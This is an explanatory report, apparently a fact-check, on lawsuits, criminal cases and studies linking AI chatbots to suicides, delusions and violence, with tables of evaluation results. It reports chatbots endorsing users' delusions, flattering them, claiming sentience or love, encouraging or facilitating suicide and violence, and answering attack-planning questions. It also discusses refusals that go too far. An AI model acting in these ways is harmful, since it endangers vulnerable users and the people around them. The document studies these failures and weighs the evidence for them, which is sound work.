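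"Rejected" is slightly too strong. The judge, Anne Conway, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case, the Peraltas' and several others, so the court never issued a final ruling.

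In California, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered at the end of January 2026 that a group of suits against OpenAI go forward together. The Daily Journal counted 13 suits in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), while MLex counted 12 in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists all seven suits from November 2025. Coordination lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions, but it is not a ruling on who is right.

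In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out important circumstances. That advice is self-interested but reasonable. In early December, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether they could hold the company legally responsible. No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot contributed to any of these deaths.

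Character.AI's bankruptcy is another obstacle for families with claims against the company. It announced the bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

A US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people seeking damages are usually paid after lenders who hold collateral, so anyone with a new claim or an unpaid settlement may recover only part of the money. The terms of the January settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the Garcias and Peraltas could lose, if anything. Google, which is not bankrupt, was also a defendant in those cases.

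The sale could also affect evidence. Character.AI says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. That protects their privacy, but a family that has not yet sued may need those chats to be preserved.

### Whether a chatbot convinced a child

Russell told NDTV that AI systems had convinced some people's children to kill themselves. The Habib suit is the only one of these cases in which a family alleges that a chatbot gave a child with no earlier problems a reason to die, but he can't have been relying on it, because the NDTV clip was online six months before the family filed. The evidence available to him was mostly about Raine, Setzer, Peralta and Lacey.

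Raine had been suicidal for years, and his log shows the chatbot encouraging and facilitating his suicide. Setzer's log shows a character inviting him "home", and his mother alleges that one reply dismissed a doubt he had about his plan. If the full exchange confirms this, that reply would be the best evidence of persuasion in a child's case, but he reportedly doubted whether the plan would work, not whether to live. Hero told Peralta not to think of suicide as a solution. In Lacey's case, the main allegation is that the chatbot gave practical help.

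"Convincing" is therefore stronger than the evidence Russell had. Raine's log would support the weaker claim that a chatbot encouraged a child to kill himself. The plural "children" is harder to support if it means only minors. It is easier to support if it includes adult sons and daughters, since ChatGPT plainly encouraged Shamblin, an adult.

### The transcript Russell described in Munich

According to The New World, Russell cited transcripts in which an AI system knew that a child was suicidal and wrote, "I'm with you. I will hold your hand as this happens". No published part of the transcripts contains those words.

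The closest wording to Russell's description is in Shamblin's log, where ChatGPT told him it was with him all the way. It was keeping him company as he prepared to die, as Russell described, but Shamblin was 23. In November 2025, the BBC reported that ChatGPT had similarly told a young Ukrainian woman it would be with her to the end if she chose death. She survived, and was also an adult.

Among the children, Raine's case most closely matches Russell's description. ChatGPT's stored notes recorded that he was 16, according to Edelson PC. After he reported a suicide attempt in March, ChatGPT offered to sit with him in the moment and said it was not going anywhere. It made this offer after an attempt, not during one, and it suggested help at other times, so Russell's criticism that the system should have recommended a therapist fits only some of the conversation.

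Russell or the columnist may have combined the two cases, since both logs were in the news shortly before the conference. Russell may also have seen an unpublished transcript. Raine's log shows that a chatbot did offer companionship to a suicidal child when he urgently needed other people, but the quotation remains unverified.

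## Violence against others linked to chatbots

Chatbots have reassured people who were planning violence, agreed with the delusions of people who then became violent, and answered questions that may have helped attackers prepare. No public record shows that a chatbot talked an undecided person into killing someone else, and Russell has not claimed that this has happened.

### The man who planned to kill the Queen

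The best evidence of encouragement comes from a British criminal case. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month exchanging thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offenses. Hilliard (2023) described the exchanges in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, which makes this account much more reliable than a complaint.

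On 13 December Chail asked Sarai whether he was mad or delusional, and the chatbot said it did not think so. A few days later he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The prosecution said the chatbot called this "very wise" and told him it thought he could do it (The Journal, 2023). On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

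These replies encouraged him, but they cannot have given him the idea. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, and that spring he applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought his weapon on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika on 2 December. The judge found that he had conceived the plan before he became psychotic, and that the psychosis began in September at the earliest.

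Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. Dr Brown, who was treating him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, said that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, a prosecution expert, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail also told Brown that he had been looking forward to joining Sarai, the chatbot, after death. On Christmas Eve, it had agreed that they would be united in death.

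The judge attributed only one of Chail's actions to the chatbot's words, which was his decision to abandon the plan. On 11 December, after Chail said he would probably die, the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and realized he was not a killer, and the judge accepted this explanation. It is open to some doubt, because Chail's accounts of his state of mind varied and he surrendered only after an officer had seen him. But anyone who uses this record to blame the chatbot for reinforcing his plan should also give it some credit for ending it.

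The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with a further five years on license. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, so the court did not consider whether the company was at fault.

### The Texas complaint

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One family's 17-year-old autistic son, J.F., had complained to a Character.AI chatbot that his parents restricted his screen time. According to a screenshot in the complaint, the chatbot replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after a decade of abuse, and that such stories made it understand "a little bit why it happens."

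The published reply mentions killings that followed years of abuse, so it is less direct than the summary people often give, that a chatbot called it understandable to kill parents over screen limits. It is hardly better, though, because the chatbot likened a limit on phone use to that abuse. In the published exchange, the character also raised the subject of killing, which Sarai never did with Chail.

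J.F. did not kill anyone, but his family alleges that he became withdrawn, harmed himself and attacked his mother when she tried to take away his phone. Conflict at home could explain both the violence and the complaints he typed to the chatbot. Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit but said it had guardrails for teenagers. The January 2026 settlements covered this case too, so no court will decide whether the chatbot influenced him.

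### Delusions confirmed before an attack

Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Connecticut, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Hawkinson (2025) reported that he had a history of mental health struggles.

Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In them, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and agreed that his mother was spying on him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. The videos are unusually good evidence because he posted them before anyone had a legal case to support, although he chose what to show. They establish that ChatGPT confirmed a delusion about his mother, whom he later killed. They do not show it suggesting that he hurt her, and the published chats contain no discussion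 of killing her or himself.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Altman that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia and directed it at her. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) described the suit as the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI less than three weeks later. Its lawyers go further, arguing in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that ChatGPT "encouraged and convinced" him to kill his mother and himself. The published chats do not support the claim that ChatGPT convinced him, though the unpublished ones might. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

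In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the other suit proceeded in California state court. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the federal case focuses on his suicide and the state case on the killing, so resolving one might not resolve the other. The judge did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame for either death.

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Floridian diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, died in April 2025. The *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone* reported his case that June, relying on his father's account and chat logs. Taylor had come to believe that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. When he wrote about violent revenge on Altman, ChatGPT replied that he should be angry and "want blood".

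If the logs are genuine, ChatGPT confirmed Taylor's delusion and encouraged violence more plainly than Sarai did. But Taylor does not seem to have gone near anyone at OpenAI. He hit his father during an argument about the chatbot, and his father called the police. While waiting for them, Taylor told ChatGPT he was going to die that day, and it gave him crisis resources. He then charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him. His father had warned them that his son was ill and asked them to use less-lethal weapons.

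The chatbot therefore approved of revenge well before a confrontation that involved different people, and the police response also mattered. OpenAI told the *Times* that it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behavior. No court seems to have examined Taylor's death.

### Practical help for attackers

Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University in April 2025. Reporters at the Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, supplied by the family of Robert Morales, one of the men who died. The last messages were from minutes before the shooting. Ikner asked how to use the weapons he had, when the student union might be busy, and how the news media and the state treat school shooters.

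The messages also show someone in despair, though they are not a diagnosis. He asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and the night before the shooting he wrote that he believed God had given up on him. ChatGPT tried to console him after the question about the point of life, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university.

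OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", Fortune (2026) reported. This is a reasonable defense against the charge that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but a much weaker one against the charge that it facilitated it. Unlike a library book about firearms, ChatGPT had months of messages from the same user, and a question about a campus building's busy hours means something different after one about a shooting there. Even so, Ikner could probably have found the same facts elsewhere, so it is hard to know whether the answers made the attack deadlier or more likely.

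The victims' lawyers make stronger claims. A lawyer for the widow of Tiru Chabba, the other man who died, said that Ikner and ChatGPT "planned this shooting together", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*. The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), which a survivor filed in July, alleges that the program "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. The reported questions support "assisted", at least if Ikner used the answers, but they don't show ChatGPT proposing or approving of an attack. Ikner's trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026.

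Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. The comparison leaves out intent, which is the hardest question. A human accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime, and prosecutors would struggle to show that a program, or an employee who never saw the chats, intended to do so. Uthmeier's office has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting possible crimes, so the inquiry seems to be partly about what the company's staff should have done.

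The Florida Attorney General has an easier task in his civil suit of June 2026. It has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The trade-practices claim, like those of the other states, depends mainly on how OpenAI sold the product. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Florida alleges in its complaint that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages", but the complaint is poor evidence for this. It draws largely on news articles and other public reports, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. The Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase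 for things a party believes but has not witnessed.

Investigators have linked chatbots to other attacks. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and died. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information while preparing the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information along with warnings against illegal activity. The FBI said he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, and federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up explosives. Both men also used other sources, and nobody has published evidence that a chatbot encouraged either of them.

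James Gates, a North Carolina man, sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2026 after surviving what he says was his estranged wife's attempt to murder him, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported that he alleges ChatGPT fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing after a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. If a log contains such a plan, OpenAI could hardly argue that the information was already public. This is one side's account of a bitter marriage, and no court has tested it yet.

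### Whether companies must report dangerous users

The largest group of lawsuits over an attack mostly concerns what OpenAI failed to do after reading a user's messages. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's systems flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

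The company does not dispute these facts. It says it considered referring the first account to the police but decided that her messages did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. Altman apologized to the town in April.

The families dispute how the company reached its decision. In newer complaints, they allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The families say the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Internal messages could confirm or refute this fairly quickly. If it is true, the company's defense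 that it applied a neutral threshold would be much weaker.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that there were 37 claims by September. British Columbia's premier accused the company of walking away from mediation, and the province then sued too. OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that a case about Canadian policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools belongs in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is reasonable, but the choice of court also matters financially to both sides because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering.

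The choice could also affect whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. People in the United States generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, ruling that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Lawyers can argue that a company that reviews its users' confidences is in a similar position. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI's reviewers usually have only text from someone they have never met.

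A low threshold for reporting would also harm innocent people. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 12,000 people, including novelists and frightened teenagers, who might then find an armed officer at the door. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to chatbots, and so lose the chance of a sensible reply. These risks are a good reason to have a person review each case before anyone calls the police. They do less to justify OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar, because staff had already reviewed her account and thought it serious enough to ban.

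It is uncertain whether a report to police would have prevented the attack. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had been to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to look into her again, or they might have recorded it without acting on it. The families' case doesn't depend on showing that ChatGPT encouraged her, and her conversations with it are not public.

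In another case, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court in April 2026 to make OpenAI cut off a user and ensure he had not opened new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026)). A ban may do little to protect anyone if the user can register again, as Van Rootselaar did.

### Why violence is harder to attribute than self-harm

Researchers have far fewer attacks than suicides to study, and the attacks vary widely, including a planned assassination, a killing within a family and a school shooting. The attackers all used a chatbot, but, as with suicides, that alone proves almost nothing about the cause. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's weekly users killed people at that rate, they would commit about 70,000 homicides a year even if the program had no effect. The real number is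 probably lower, because users are more common in richer and safer countries, but it would still be large.

Severe mental illness makes it hard to tell how much chatbots contributed in the cases involving delusions. Chail was psychotic by the time he reached the castle, and Taylor had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, so either man might have become violent without a chatbot. But illness alone does not explain the violence, since most people with psychosis never attack anyone. A chatbot that agrees a relative is a poisoner could plausibly make violence more likely in the few who might attack someone. Judging whether it did would require knowing how fixed the belief was before the chatbot confirmed it.

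The evidence is also harder to get than in suicide cases. Parents can often open their child's phone after a suicide, as the Raines did, but the police usually take an attacker's devices, and the chatbot company holds the account. The victims' families have no automatic right to either. The Morales family obtained Ikner's messages, but Adams's estate said in its lawsuit that OpenAI had refused to hand over Soelberg's full chats. The RCMP have reviewed Van Rootselaar's devices but have not published her conversations.

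An attacker who survives also has a motive to blame the chatbot, since a judge or jury may be more lenient with someone it encouraged. Chail told his doctors different things at different times about how real Sarai had seemed. A chat log is therefore better evidence than an attacker's later account of the conversation.

### What remains without the untested allegations

Only the Chail case has findings from a court that heard evidence about the conversations. Chail's Replika companion reassured him after he told it he was an assassin, and at another point told him that his purpose was to live. He had formed his plan before he started using the app.

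OpenAI's admissions about Tumbler Ridge would also remain. The company banned an account over violent content, considered telling the police but decided against it, and then missed a second account. The claim that its public relations staff overruled its investigators would be dropped.

If the published conversations are genuine, they also show that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his mother was plotting against him, told Taylor that he should want blood, and answered Ikner's questions about weapons and a campus building. They also show a Character.AI chatbot expressing some understanding of children who kill their parents. The claims that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg, planned a shooting with Ikner or wrote a murder plan for Gates's wife would still be unsupported. The remaining evidence supports "encouraged" for Chail and Taylor and "confirmed a delusion" for Soelberg and Taylor, but does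 not support "convinced" for anyone.

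## What studies of conversations and tests of chatbots show

The lawsuits and published logs show what chatbots wrote to a small number of people who came to harm, but they can't establish how often chatbots reply like that or whether newer models still do. Researchers have tried to answer those questions by studying many conversations and by giving several models the same messages.

### Nineteen chat logs

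Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who, according to them or their families, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers collected some logs from volunteers through an online survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. They got others through the Human Line Project, the support group that also collected the accounts Morrin and colleagues analyzed. They left out logs that were not in English, that they could not process, or that showed no sign of delusions. Where the model was known, most conversations were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

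The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were far too many messages to read, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label each one, given the three messages before it. Team members then made 560 of these judgments themselves. Gemini's labels matched their majority view 77.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.57. Two team members also read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected the label for 12 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked violent, which left 69 and 82.

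The table shows how the chatbots responded over the next few messages. The rows overlap because a chatbot can acknowledge someone's pain and also discourage or encourage the act.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm or pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

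The paper contradicts itself on the last figure. Its introduction and its chart say that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, but a sentence in the results says 17%. The higher number is almost certainly the intended one. The researchers estimated each share as

$$\frac{s + 2p}{n + 2}$$

where *n* is the number of user messages, *s* is how many of them led to that response, and *p* is how often the response would turn up anyway. For rare responses *p* is close to zero. With 82 violent messages, 28 encouraging responses give 28/84, or 33.3%, and 14 discouraging ones give 14/84, or 16.7%. So the 17% looks like the share for discouraging violence, put in the wrong sentence. By the same formula, the 9.9% for self-harm comes from seven messages out of 69.

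Even these corrected figures are uncertain, because the two readers checked the users' messages by hand but not the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that Gemini had marked as facilitating self-harm and 3 of the 10 it had marked as facilitating violence. If the same rate applied to the table, the seven self-harm cases would fall to about two and the 28 violent ones to about eight. The actual drop is probably smaller, because a reply to a suicidal message is more likely to be about suicide than a reply taken from anywhere in the logs.

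A few people also sent most of the suicidal and violent messages. Only three of the 19 participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and two sent five or more violent ones. Some participants had already appeared in the press, and one of the paper's examples of a chatbot facilitating violence contains the "want blood" reply to Alexander Taylor. The study is therefore not wholly independent of the published cases.

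None of these percentages is a rate for chatbot users in general. The study had only 19 volunteers, so its results could be the same whether one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has an experience like this (about 1,200 people) or one in a thousand does (1.2 million). The 9.9% doesn't apply to suicidal users as a group either, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide had little reason to answer a survey about harm.

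The study also has no comparison group. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but chatbots may be just as sycophantic with people who come to no harm.

The logs do support Russell's remark that chatbots claim to be conscious or in love. In all but one log the chatbot said or implied that it had feelings or was sentient, and it did so in about a fifth of all chatbot messages. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same point. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already absorbed are more likely to flirt.

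### 185 reports of harm

Morrin and colleagues had a larger group but much less information about each person. The Human Line Project collected the 185 accounts between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 from the people affected and 90 from others who knew them. The clinicians who read them found:

- Delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In 50 of these, the chatbot had confirmed the person's beliefs.
- Suicidal ideation in 11 reports and death by suicide in 4.
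- Harm to other people in 5 reports.
- Social isolation in 56.8%, the breakdown of a relationship in 33.0% and the loss of a job in 16.8%.
- Recovery in 8 reports, and symptoms that were still continuing in 30.

Morrin and colleagues treat these counts as an early warning, not as evidence of rates or causes, and they warn that something missing from a report may still have happened. The count of 11 for suicidal ideation is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had a checklist of harms that included deaths, psychosis and delusions but not suicidal thoughts. The form also included a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive. That may partly explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 reports with delusions.

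All four suicides were among the 90 second-hand reports, only one of which concerned someone under 18. At most one of the four therefore seems to have been a minor, so these deaths provide very little support for Russell's claim if he meant young children or teenagers.

Most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with these changes making ChatGPT more dangerous. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and the survey opened in August, when events from the spring and summer were easier to remember than older ones.

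### Attachment and psychosis

Russell's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, as reported, suggests that users first become attached to a chatbot and then lose touch with reality. The researchers can't test this properly with the chat logs because they excluded everyone without delusions, so they don't know how many attached users stayed well.

The logs show that delusions can develop in more than one way. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character, which is close to what Russell describes. Another was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation. That user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Every participant expressed some affection for the chatbot, but in cases like the second, the affection may have resulted from the supposed discovery.

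The short-term pattern does not fit Russell's account very well either. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high. The odds that the user would say something delusional were only about 0.4 times the usual level. But three messages are too few to show the effects of attachment over several months.

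Morrin and colleagues found that companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but it appeared in only 20.0% of reports. Creativity or leisure appeared in 19.5%. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of reports and the worsening of an existing one in 11.4%. These figures don't reliably show that chatbots mostly affect people who were previously well, because the raters agreed poorly on which illnesses were new (kappa 0.35) and the relatives' form did not ask about earlier diagnoses.

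A 2025 case report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had barely slept, and both can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily. Her doctors could not isolate the chatbot's effect, even with her medical history and chat logs.

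A 2026 study by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched a large psychiatric service's case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The notes are useful because clinicians wrote them while treating patients, not for a lawsuit or a survey about AI. But a clinician who never asked about chatbots would have written nothing about them. The patients were also already receiving psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence on whether a healthy person's attachment to a chatbot can bring on psychosis.

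Some people have both become attached to a chatbot and developed delusions about it, and chatbots have often confirmed those delusions. The order of events Russell describes is plausible for some of these people. To show that attachment raises the risk of delusions, researchers would need to measure attachment in a large group of healthy users and then see who became ill, taking account of sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms.

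### Thirty questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, led the best-known controlled test, which came out in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued OpenAI. Working with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, his team wrote 30 questions about suicide and graded them by risk, according to Associated Press' *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025). A request for general statistics was low-risk, for example, and a request for instructions was high-risk. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered it directly.

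All three chatbots declined to answer the six questions in the highest-risk category, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). They did much worse in the second-highest category, which included questions comparing how deadly different methods are. ChatGPT directly answered questions in that category 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. In their review of 11 studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) note that the chatbots were about as likely to answer high-risk questions as low-risk ones.

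Gemini answered least often and sometimes refused to give even basic statistics. McBain thought Google might have "gone overboard". A refusal is not always the safer response. One medium-risk question, for example, came from someone having suicidal thoughts who wanted advice. The researchers did not rate the quality of the replies, so a thoughtful answer to that person and one that names a dangerous method would both count as direct answers.

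These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all date from 2024. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to three later OpenAI models. The table gives the average share of direct answers.

| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
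| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high | 0.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 handled the high-risk questions more cautiously than ChatGPT had in the RAND test, but GPT-5.1 lost that improvement and GPT-5.2 regained only part of it. GPT-5.1 answered questions in the top category 13.7% of the time, mostly because of a single question that it answered 81% of the time.

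The researchers found the same pattern with requests for harmful material about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 produced it 12% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers added that the material was for a presentation, the rates were 13%, 54% and 23%. All three models were close to perfect on two other sets of tests, one of plainly dangerous requests and one of attempts to get around the safeguards over several messages.

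Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes a rival therapy chatbot called Ash, so they had a commercial reason to show general chatbots failing. The researchers also tested the OpenAI models through the developer interface, which may lack some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. Neither problem explains why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, because they tested both the same way.

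### Replaying real conversations

A chatbot that handles one frightening question well may still do badly after hundreds of messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations from 18 of the people who had supplied chat logs. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown particular kinds of behavior. They gave a new model each stretch up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to judge that reply. For the next message, they returned to the original transcript, so the new model's replies never became part of the conversation.

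The table gives the share of replies that showed each behavior. Lower is better in the first three columns of figures and higher is better in the last two.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 19.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 16.6% |
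| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 20.1% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 13.2% | 3.0% | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 20.6% | 37.4% |

Comparing the new models with the original chatbots exaggerates the progress. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. This is partly because they had picked conversations that went badly, and a second run of the same model would usually go better. The app's memory and hidden instructions, which were missing from the test, may also have made the original replies worse.

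Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in the same test is fairer and still shows a very large improvement. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, and it discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. The evidence that it facilitates harm less often is weaker. GPT-4o's combined rate of facilitating violence and self-harm was 6.2 percentage points higher, but the plausible range for that difference was wide, from 0 to 15.2 points, because only a handful of people's conversations contained such replies.

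But newer models are not always better. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions, and Claude Opus 4.7 facilitated violence more often than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20, a 2026 model, did about as badly on violence and self-harm as the original chatbots had in conversations selected because their replies were bad. A parent whose child uses a chatbot would learn more from knowing which model it runs on than from knowing that models are improving on average.

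Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less safe. With the usual 20 messages or fewer, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the replies meant to test this. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, that rose to 41.1%. They also tried to separate the effect of length from that of the earlier chatbot's bad behavior, and found that 100 extra messages made GPT-5.4 about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage violence and self-harm. OpenAI had already acknowledged this kind of weakness in 2025.

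This helps explain how a model can refuse the most dangerous questions in a test and still encourage someone after months of conversation. An inability to recognize good replies doesn't fully explain the problem. In another 2025 test by McBain, described in the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, models judged possible replies to suicidal people in 24 invented scenarios. ChatGPT scored about as well as counselors with master's degrees, Claude scored better than trained mental health professionals, and Gemini scored about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies somewhat too highly compared with experts in suicide.

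*DelusionEval* may make a new model look worse than it is, because the model might never have let a conversation reach the point where the test begins. It may also make the model look better than it is, because the model's own mistakes can't build up over the conversation. The test does not cover models released after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show how safe the newest chatbots were in December 2026.

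### Simulated users

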